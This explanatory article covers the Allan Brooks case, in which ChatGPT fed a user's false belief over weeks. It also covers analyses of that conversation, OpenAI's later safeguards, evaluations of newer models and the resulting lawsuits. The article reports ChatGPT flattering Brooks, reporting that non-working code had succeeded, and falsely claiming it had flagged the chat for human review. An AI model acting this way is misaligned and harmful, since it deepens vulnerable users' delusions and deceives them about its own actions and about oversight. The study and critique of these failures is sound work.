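# Reception and aftermath of Dylan Freedman and Kashmir Hill's reporting on chatbot delusions

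## The Brooks transcript and its two analyses

On August 8, 2025, the New York Times published *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, an analysis by the reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of a conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter and divorced father of three who lived outside Toronto. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days in May 2025. He came to believe, wrongly, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption behind the world's payments and power a levitation machine. In October 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published a second study of the same conversation. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT and faces several lawsuits, including one from Brooks.

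Many accounts of people losing touch with reality after long chatbot sessions depend on the memory of the person or a relative. Brooks exported the whole transcript, more than 3,000 pages, so others can check what he and the chatbot wrote.

Three terms recur in writing about such cases. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, traced it partly to training, in which people rate a model's answers and tend to like the ones that praise them. A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which a user's false belief and a chatbot's agreement strengthen each other. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, researchers describe a person bringing up a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model affirming it, sometimes helping to elaborate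 it, without the pushback that a friend or therapist would offer. Dohnány and colleagues, writing in Nature Mental Health, describe a similar feedback loop between chatbot behavior and human cognitive bias, though part of their support comes from simulations they present only as a proof of concept. The press uses "AI psychosis" for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Psychosis means a loss of contact with reality, but an article from McGill University points out that "AI psychosis" is not a recognized diagnosis.

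### From pi to the National Security Agency

The conversation began on May 6, when Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about the digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The discussion drifted toward physics, and he remarked that current methods looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Toner identified that moment as the point where fairly plain and accurate answers gave way to flattery. In *Man vs. Machine*, a profile for Toronto Life, Milton (2026) counted only 36 messages between the first question about pi and ChatGPT's claim that Brooks had "pierced the veil." Around midnight, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy," and when he objected that he had never finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent.

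Over the following days Brooks, who had nicknamed the chatbot Lawrence, worked with it on chronoarithmics, a framework based on the idea that numbers take on new properties as time passes. ChatGPT proposed applying it to cryptography and at first generated real programs. When these made little progress, it reported success anyway, and Brooks lacked the training to notice. Hill and Freedman showed the material to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who recognized the problem. Tao said that the material blurred technical terms with looser uses of the same words, and that a language model asked for code to verify something will often cheat.

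On May 15 Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others to warn them that the encryption might have been broken. He used disclosure packages that ChatGPT had drafted, and on its advice he presented himself on LinkedIn as an independent researcher. One expert replied and asked for proof. Two days later ChatGPT told him that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable," and Brooks began checking through the curtains before he went outside. He ate little, slept badly and smoked more cannabis than usual. By the third week he was writing to astronomers about a message from aliens.

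### How Hill and Freedman worked

Hill and Freedman found Brooks through a comment he posted on Reddit after the episode. He gave them a full export of his ChatGPT history, and they analyzed the part that starts on May 6. Brooks had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, across more than 5,000 exchanges. The reporters read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI systems to search excerpts by theme and summarize the logs by day, and wrote code to check their statistics. With Brooks's permission, they sent parts of the transcript to outside experts and to OpenAI. They also disclosed that their newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright.

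Freedman and Hill counted more than 50 times that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check, or two or three times a day on average. Each time, it reassured him. Brooks did question what he read, but he kept putting his questions to the system that was producing the story. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines" because they predict the next words partly from the conversation so far. In a conversation about an earth-shattering discovery, they are unlikely to advise the user to get some sleep. She said a memory feature that OpenAI had introduced earlier that year may have made this worse, because even a new chat drew on the old ones.

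The experts' readings of the text are weaker evidence than the counts, and clinicians disagreed about whether Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. A therapist he began seeing in July told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan relied only on the text, while the therapist met Brooks weeks after the belief had collapsed. One of the best-documented cases of "AI psychosis" may well not have been psychosis in the medical sense. The lack of a psychiatric history doesn't settle the question, because people may have risk factors they don't know about, as the psychiatrist John Torous told Time.

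Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist, noticed how often ChatGPT pressed Brooks to act immediately against some threat. He speculated that the model had picked up the plot arcs of thrillers, and that the cliffhangers might come from OpenAI optimizing for engagement. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at the company, said it optimizes for retention instead, meaning it wants people to come back regularly rather than stay for hours. One user's chat log isn't enough to determine which it optimizes for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that when conversations go down a rabbit hole, "we try to cut them off" or suggest another way of thinking, but Vasan found no sign of that in what she read.

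### The same conversation in other chatbots

To test whether the problem was specific to ChatGPT, Hill and Freedman gave parts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each time, they supplied fewer than 20 messages as context and asked the model for the next reply to Brooks. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. In one message, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day. All three chatbots told him his breakthroughs were real and encouraged him to eat.

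Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, told the reporters that in long conversations chatbots can struggle to recognize that what they are saying has become absurd and to correct course. She said Anthropic was trying to get Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern at mood shifts or grandiose thoughts. She is probably right about long conversations, but the test suggests that length is not necessary. At the transcript's average message length, 20 messages come to a couple of thousand words, and an established premise seems to have been enough.

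The test began after the delusion was under way, however, so it does not show whether Claude or Gemini would have led Brooks there from a question about pi. The reporters also used the programming interfaces that companies offer to software developers, because these let them rebuild a dialogue, whereas Brooks had used an ordinary chat app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit based on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, compares the two kinds of access directly and notes that researchers almost never test the apps people actually use. The companies' chatbots also behaved less alike in a later test. When researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions while a newer ChatGPT model and Claude held back, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot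 Safety*.

A chatbot also helped to end the episode. Late in May, with no expert answering his messages, Brooks described the work to Gemini, which he used in his job. It put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." Hill and Freedman say this differed from the result of their own test because Gemini got the whole fantastic scenario in one message, without weeks of build-up. According to Milton, though, Brooks had already consulted Gemini about a week earlier, and it had answered that, if the theory held, his mind would be almost unprecedented in human history. Brooks took that as encouragement. On May 24, having realized that his first prompts were leading, he opened a new chat and asked in neutral terms how likely such a claim was to be wrong. So the wording of the question probably mattered as well as the empty context. He then spent half an hour pasting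 each chatbot's answers into the other until ChatGPT conceded that it had made everything up.

Other outlets quickly picked up the story. The Indian news site DT Next reprinted the article in full, Longreads recommended it, and The Verge's podcast Decoder linked to it in the notes for *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis*. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, a group that includes several psychiatrists, presented Brooks as the fourth case in a series. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that advanced AI threatens human survival, retells his story in *AI-Induced Psychosis* as a sign that a model can describe good conduct without following it. These retellings spread the case but add no independent evidence about it, whereas Adler went back to the transcript.

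### Adler's study

According to his profile at Roots of Progress, Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where he led teams including the one that evaluated models for dangerous capabilities. He announced his departure in January 2025, warning that AI companies were racing ahead without adequate safety solutions. Brooks gave him permission to study the chats. In early October he published *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) in his newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI, and later that month he wrote about the subject in the opinion section of the Times.

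Adler ran a set of classifiers on a single chat of more than 200 messages. OpenAI had built them with MIT and made them open source, Futurism reported. A classifier here is a program, usually a language model with a fixed prompt, that labels each message for one trait. The code appears to be the set cataloged in Ecosyste.ms' *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025), which OpenAI put online on March 17, 2025, seven weeks before Brooks asked about pi. By Milton's account, the classifiers labeled 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91 percent as flattering him for being unique.

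An exchange from the first day shows roughly how such a label is produced, though the labels here are illustrative, not Adler's. Brooks muses that traditional geometry only measures still frames in a moving picture. ChatGPT replies that he is putting into words what some of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy "are only beginning to whisper." The program gives a language model this reply and a description of the trait, and in effect asks whether the reply tells the user that he is special. The answer is yes, because the reply ranks a beginner with the leading minds of the field. For unwavering agreement, the program asks whether the reply endorses the user's view without reservation, and the answer is again yes. Repeating this for every reply in the chat and dividing the number of yeses by the total gives a percentage like Adler's.

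Some messages are harder to classify. On May 13, Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real." The reply contradicts the doubt in his question but supports his theory, so whether a classifier should label it as agreement depends on how much of the earlier conversation it receives. After the break, Brooks wrote that ChatGPT was dangerous, and it told him he was right to say so. A crude label for agreement would group that reply with the flattery.

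The percentages describe only one chat from one man's history, about 4 percent of the exchanges in the transcript if the 200-odd messages are all ChatGPT's. This is a bigger problem than the borderline messages, and a more serious one is that Adler had no comparison group of ordinary chats. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT so obsequious that users complained, and a chat about recipes that spring might also have scored high on agreement. Without a comparison, we can't tell from the 86 percent figure how unusual this conversation was, or how many harmless users an alarm set at that level would flag.

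A weaker version of Adler's argument holds up. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." This fits later reporting by Hill and her colleague Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, who found that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Milton goes further and concludes that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent the spiral, but that doesn't follow from its ability to detect flattery. The company would still have had to pick this chat out from those of some 700 million weekly users and then intervene effectively.

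### A report that went nowhere

Adler's best-supported finding does not depend on a classifier. Once Brooks understood what had happened, he wrote that OpenAI had to hear about it immediately. ChatGPT answered that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT replied that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT answered that the conversation was now marked for human review "as a high-severity incident."

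ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review nor reach OpenAI's flagging system, as Wilkins explains in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. Its claims otherwise were so insistent that Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, wondered whether the company had added the function since he left. OpenAI confirmed to him that it had not. The transcript and the company's statement agree on this point, which makes it among the best-supported in the case. Adler also points to another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

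Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. He described the severe psychological effect on him, said ChatGPT had encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons and advised him to contact government agencies, and offered full transcripts. He received an automated screening message, then a reply about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. Brooks wrote back that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next reply was about hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to state falsehoods, and suggested that he give bad responses a thumbs-down. Hill and Freedman report one further reply, apparently from a human, which acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards." When Nolan asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI said that the interactions involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since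 improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### What the recommendations would have changed

In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz condenses Adler's advice to a handful of measures, which would have applied at quite different points in the Brooks case.

One change would be to have the model ask follow-up questions less often. In the first days, ChatGPT kept ending its replies by asking whether Brooks wanted to write a thesis or name the theory. Fewer of these offers would have given him more natural places to stop. The change is modest, and since Brooks had plenty of ideas of his own, it might only have slowed the delusion's development.

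Adler also recommends that companies nudge users to start new chats instead of continuing long ones. OpenAI had announced reminders to take breaks four days before the Times article appeared. The best argument for new chats is the May 24 exchange with Gemini, which had none of the history and immediately answered a neutral question correctly. But Toner's point about memory weakens this argument, because a new ChatGPT session that draws on old ones is not a clean start. The nudge would probably have worked for Brooks only with memory switched off, and perhaps only if he had asked a question that didn't invite praise.

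Classifiers could have allowed the earliest intervention. ChatGPT was flattering Brooks within hours, well before he wrote to any agency, and a system that watched for this pattern could have switched him to a more skeptical model or sent the chat to a human reviewer. How well this would have worked depends on the false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured.

While Brooks still believed in the mathematics, ChatGPT falsely told him that it could keep working while he slept. A plain statement of its limits might have strengthened his doubts. After he stopped believing, honesty about what it could do would have sent him straight to the support team and spared him hours of waiting on a report that did not exist.

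Better support staffing comes last in the sequence. Brooks wrote to OpenAI after the delusion had ended, so a prompt and competent reply could have spared him only the second disappointment. It might have done more for other users, because he had told the company that he feared others "may not be as lucky to step away" and was offering it the whole transcript.

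## OpenAI's statements and product changes

OpenAI withdrew a botched update to GPT-4o, its default model, a week before Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on May 6, 2025. Over the next year the company replaced that model, added reminders and alerts, and published an estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from OpenAI, though the Times has reported on the decisions behind them and outside researchers have tested some of the newer models.

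### The update OpenAI withdrew

During training, reward signals score a chat model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. For the update of April 25, 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Trial users liked the update, and OpenAI released it although some staff who test each model by hand thought it felt slightly off. Users complained about the flattery, and on April 28 the company began restoring the previous version. A week after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new signal and other changes had probably weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

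In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a harsher account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI chose the update from several versions. The one it chose, known internally as HH, stood out because trial users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts conflict unless the Slack discussion was separate from the formal testing, but in both, users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts.

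Brooks started his conversation a week after the rollback, so the flattery in his transcript presumably came from the version OpenAI had restored as a fix. This was GG, a late-March release that OpenAI described as having "more balanced responses." Altman, however, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because an older version would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. Hill said in Galaxy Brain's *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025) that she didn't think OpenAI had realized how badly it was affecting users.

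### Reminders, a new model and routing

On August 4, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company was still developing tools to detect distress, but a break reminder took effect that day. After a long session, a box appears with the words "Just checking in" and a question about whether this is a good time for a break. The user can click "Keep chatting" to continue. OpenAI did not publish how long a session has to be. Brooks would probably have clicked through, since he averaged about 14 hours a day with the chatbot and told it he was obsessed.

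GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default the same month. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said the new model reduced poor responses to mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. A team from Stanford and the child-safety group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o, so the people most attached to the old model could return to it.

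In the same post, dated August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates those safeguards. In another example, closer to Brooks's case, a user who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might take this as play and reinforce the idea by asking curious questions, and promised an update to GPT-5 that would bring such a user back to reality.

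On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its tests had found that these models apply safety rules more consistently. According to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, a sign of acute distress triggers the switch whichever model the user has chosen, and ChatGPT names the active model when asked. But Brooks was elated for much of the three weeks, so a system that waited for distress could easily have missed the first days, when the delusion took hold.

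OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29. They apply to teenagers' accounts, so they don't cover adults such as the 47-year-old man in Freedman and Hill's reporting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and once the teenager accepts, ChatGPT reduces graphic content and romantic or violent roleplay. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off its memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the case and contacts the parent when it finds signs of acute distress. The alert doesn't include specific information from the chat, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). OpenAI warned of false alarms and said that determined users could get around the content protections. A teenager can also unlink the account, but OpenAI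 then notifies the parent.

### Whether the Times article caused any of this

None of these announcements names Brooks or the August 8 article. The Times sent OpenAI excerpts from the transcript before publication, so the company may already have known about the case by its August 4 announcement. The inquiry could have influenced the announcement's timing or its sentence about delusions, but it can't explain the whole announcement, which also describes work with more than 90 physicians on ways to evaluate long conversations.

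OpenAI had been receiving warnings for months. In March, Altman and other executives got many emails from people who believed ChatGPT had shown them the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to the new behavior. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users.

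An earlier article by Hill about delusional spirals prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. The article's subjects included Eugene Torres, an accountant to whom ChatGPT had seemed to confirm that he lived in a simulation. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's response at the time, that it was already working on the problem. Hill's earlier reporting and the company's internal work could therefore explain the August 4 admission at least as well as the Brooks inquiry could.

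The August 26 post has a clearer cause. Edwards (2025) notes in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* that OpenAI published it after the Times reported on a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to wait until its next major update to share more, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. The lawsuit probably also sped up the parental controls, although OpenAI said it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year.

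No product change can be traced to the Brooks article alone. The article may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that reports of troubling conversations helped the company understand the problem. The failed April update also helped, as did a study with MIT in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

### The estimates of October 2025

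On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and good and bad responses to them. It used the guides to train the model and measure the results in three areas: severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which it defines as an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that displaces other people, wellbeing or obligations.

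| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in bad responses in real use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in bad responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score on hard cases, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

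Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people, and each of the two 0.15 percent figures is 1.2 million. Those two groups overlap somewhat because one user can fall into several categories. The suicide figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

These figures count possible signs in text, and OpenAI did not diagnose anyone. It is unclear whether the 560,000 would include someone like Brooks, because the taxonomy treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal, while the 0.07 percent refers to possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Vasan might have put Brooks in that group based on the transcript, but Brooks's therapist probably would not have.

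Rare conditions are also hard to count. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a condition and a test is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million users, the test finds 99 of the 100 real cases but also flags 9,999 healthy people, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. OpenAI did not publish its own system's error rates, so the true number could be far below 0.07 percent, or above it if the system misses many cases.

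More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from OpenAI's network helped with the research. Some wrote ideal answers or advised on the approach, and others rated responses, including more than 1,800 in the comparison between models. Two clinicians judging the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. If desirable and undesirable ratings were equally common, guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, so the standard OpenAI trains toward is fairly uncertain.

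The claimed improvement varies a lot with the measure. On the hard psychosis and mania cases, the automated scores imply that bad responses fell from 73 percent to 8 percent. Clinicians found that the updated model gave only 39 percent fewer bad responses than GPT-4o. The baselines differ and the test cases may too, so both results can be correct. But the clinicians' figure is more relevant to Brooks, because it uses GPT-4o as the baseline and relies on human judgment.

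The results also reflect poorly on the launch of GPT-5. The version that OpenAI was presenting in August as an improvement in mental health emergencies met the company's standard in only 27 percent of these cases. OpenAI chose the cases because models tend to fail on them, so the score doesn't measure performance in ordinary use. OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations, but that test covered suicide and self-harm, and the company gave no equivalent figure for delusions.

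According to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, some members of OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing did not know how the company had arrived at its figure for psychosis and mania, and wanted to know more. OpenAI has since said that its estimates may change significantly as it learns more.

### Adler's demand for data over time

Adler replied the next day in an opinion article for the Times, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler, who led the company's product safety team when it banned such content in 2021, wrote that OpenAI should prove it had mitigated the problems. He called the new statistics a small step and objected that they lacked historical comparisons. He wanted OpenAI to report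 regularly on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do on other safety matters.

He was right about prevalence, since one measurement can't show whether the share of users in trouble is rising or falling. OpenAI did compare the quality of responses with August's, but it gave only a 65 percent reduction in bad responses, which means little to an outsider who doesn't know how common they were to begin with.

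OpenAI had already warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its tools keep changing. This is a real difficulty, but the company could run each new tool on a stored sample of older conversations and publish both results. It has not given Adler comparable figures over time. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and OpenAI's May 2026 posts on new safety features do not include a new estimate of prevalence.

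The Times's reporting supports Adler's view that assurances are not enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The same kind of measure had helped HH win in April, although growth and safety can go together.

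### The end of GPT-4o and the features of 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth its admirers had missed. It did not cite safety. Business customers kept access to GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the January announcement did not change outside developers' access. The retirement removed the model at issue in the Brooks case from the ordinary app nine months after his conversation.

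In February, OpenAI said it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. This addresses the weakness Vasan had pointed out, though the company gave no results.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an alert for adult users modeled on the one for parents. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates another adult, who has to accept. If the system detects talk of self-harm suggesting serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Human reviewers then decide, ideally within an hour, whether to send a short message without any chat details. The feature works only for users who set it up, and grandiose beliefs don't trigger it.

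A week later, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can draw on in later conversations. Toner had worried that memory carried Brooks's story into each new chat, and the summaries use a form of memory to carry warnings. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses in its tests of suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent within long conversations and by 39 percent across separate ones. The notes can be wrong, and averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a user in Brooks's position still depends mainly on how the model itself answers. The areas OpenAI named for possible expansion were biology and cybersecurity.

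### Tests of the newer models

The best evidence for improvement comes from *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a City University of New York and King's College London study that simulated a delusional user. The study began with a conversation in the ordinary ChatGPT app in September 2025. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, GPT-5 Instant adopted the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him collect evidence for the simulation. By then, OpenAI had been promoting GPT-5 as less sycophantic for weeks.

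The researchers then gave this history to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side, and added a test message. In one message, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication. In another, he asks for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. The researchers sent each of twelve messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. They sent four more with the full history only. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviors, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and on four protective ones, such as challenging it or referring Lee to outside help.

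| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. By contrast, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, became safer with more history, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 when it had the first 50 turns. When asked for the letter, it declined to present the simulation as true and instead drafted an appeal for help. Nicholls told 404 Media that such progress makes it reasonable to hold AI companies to better safety practices.

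The difference between the two OpenAI models is too large to be due to chance, but it may not apply to Brooks's case. Lee's history was full of clinical warning signs, and GPT-5.2 was more lenient without it. When Lee claimed administrator rights over reality, the model treated this as a metaphor and offered to help him turn it into "a creative manifesto." Brooks was a curious man with an odd theory about numbers, and his first days gave a model even fewer warning signs. The study also used the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, from before the updates that made it more flattering. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that the study covered only five models and used a loosely controlled script.

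*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test with real conversations, was less encouraging. It had newer models write the next reply in 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original transcripts contained, but rates remained high, and newer or larger models were not consistently better. With GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, more context was associated with more delusional replies, the opposite of what Nicholls and colleagues had found for GPT-5.2. The two studies used different models and material, so neither result refutes the other, but it is too early to say that OpenAI has solved the problem of long conversations.

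Moore and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on the same histories, most of which it had helped produce, and it did much better than it had the first time. Some improvement was to be expected on a second try because they had selected harmful conversations. The test also left out parts of the real app, including memory across conversations, so it may make models look safer than they are. The test by Nicholls and colleagues also lacked this memory.

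## The lawsuits over delusions and other mental health harms

Allan Brooks sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Los Angeles on November 6, 2025. His was one of seven suits that two legal groups, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed in California that day. Four of the others concern people who died by suicide, and two come from survivors. All seven blame GPT-4o and, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025), accuse OpenAI of rushing the model's release and limiting its safety testing. By December 2026, 33 suits against the company were before one judge in San Francisco.

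### What Brooks alleges

The Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI*, an amended complaint dated the same day, makes five claims. Two are for strict product liability, which can make a company pay for harm from a dangerous product even if the company was careful. Brooks alleges that GPT-4o's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the dangers. Two more claims are for negligence on the same grounds, and he would have to show that OpenAI was careless to win them. The fifth is for unfair competition under California law.

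The alleged design defects are conflicting instructions to the model, the lack of an automatic way to end a harmful conversation, and features meant to keep users engaged. Those features include memory, sycophancy and a humanlike manner, such as telling users "I understand." The complaint also alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google event in May 2024, cutting months of planned safety evaluation to a week. It infers from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although people used it for long conversations.

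In its unfair-competition claim, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT practiced psychology without a license, which is a stretch because Brooks was asking about mathematics. The claim also alleges that within a week of his first questions about the theory, ChatGPT urged Brooks to buy a subscription so that they could "collaborate almost like lab partners," and he did.

Brooks wants damages, including punitive damages, and his subscription fees back. He also wants a court order requiring prominent warnings about psychological dependency, quarterly audits by an independent monitor and yearly disclosure of internal safety tests. The order would also require OpenAI to alert emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. This requirement goes well beyond OpenAI's May 2026 Trusted Contact feature, which is optional and doesn't cover delusions. Brooks also wants OpenAI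 to delete models built from his and other users' conversations that it obtained without appropriate safeguards.

The complaint takes most of its story from Brooks's own chats and reproduces several messages with their time stamps. It also reprints Adler's chart of classifier results, though it gives his post the wrong title and dates it a year too early. None of its 15 footnotes cites the Times. Its figures of more than 50 reality checks and 300 hours match Hill and Freedman's, but they could have come from Brooks, who had the same transcript.

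The Times article may have helped Brooks find lawyers, but there is no evidence that it caused the suit. His lawyers had already sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, in a similar case in October 2024, and the Tech Justice Law Project began preparing the first of these suits against OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

### What he has to prove

To win his design defect claim, Brooks has to show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective, that the defect harmed him, and that he suffered losses a court can compensate.

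OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In its filings, the company calls ChatGPT "a software-based service," according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees, both strict liability claims could fail. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, also says it is unclear whether strict liability applies to chatbots.

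The most helpful precedent for Brooks is Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal case in Florida about a boy who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. The court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. But the ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, and it does not bind California courts. The parties settled before any decision on the merits, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026).

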